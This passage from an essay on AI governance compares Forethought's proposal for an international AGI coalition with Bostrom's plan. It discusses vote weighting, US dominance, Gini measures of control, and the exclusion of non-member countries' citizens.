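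Suppose country A has 300 million people and 60% of the votes, and country B has 200 million people and 40%. B then creates a billion digital citizens. With one vote per person, B's share would rise to 80%. With fixed weights, it would stay at 40%, but each of A's citizens would have six times the voting power of each of B's. Forethought recognises this problem and wants the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a certain number of years, as the members of Intelsat did. The United States dominated Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, at first, but other countries later gained more power.

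The United States might dominate this project too. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* focuses on coalitions that include the United States. The detailed version of the plan would give the country 52% of the votes, enough to win any simple majority vote alone.

Bostrom's measure, the Gini coefficient, allows a rough comparison with his own plan. If a billion of the world's eight billion people were citizens of the coalition and had equal shares of control, the coefficient would be about 0.88, a little lower than for share ownership. Giving the United States 52% of the votes raises it to about 0.90. For decisions that the United States can make alone, it is 0.96, the same as for a purely American project.

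Bostrom relies on investors to restrain the host government, while Forethought relies on that government's allies. If one member became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They would need leverage, such as control over chips or part of the model's weights, because votes alone would not stop a government that decided to ignore them. The renegotiation is also doubtful, because the United States would have to reopen the agreement just when the project had given it more power than any country has ever had.

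Bostrom has practical objections to international projects. They need huge amounts of public money, take a long time to set up, and are hard to protect from spies if their staff come from many countries. Companies that already lead the field might also resist them. That resistance may have weakened since he wrote, as leaders of several frontier firms have called for a slower pace, but supporting a slowdown is a much smaller concession than handing over a company.

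The moral objection is that the coalition would leave out most of the world. Forethought replies partly by counting how many people have a say. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies that number by 100 million, whereas going from 100 million voters to everyone alive multiplies it by only about 80. This is a fair argument about the diversity of moral views in the project, but a poor answer to the excluded billions, who would have no say under either one ruler or 100 million voters.

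Forethought also fears that a global electorate would be more open to authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But excluding whole countries also excludes the people in them who agree with the coalition. A Chinese dissident imprisoned for demanding elections, for example, would have no more say than the officials who put her there.

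Forethought's proposal would offer outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. Forethought presents the proposal as unfinished, and argues only that the risk of an accidental world government makes these features more desirable, not that they are best overall.

The plan would mainly change which citizenships give people a say. People in Arequipa would gain a say only if Peru joined. If Canada joined and Brazil didn't, the Brazilian engineer in Toronto could help build the AGI but couldn't vote for any of the governments in charge of it.
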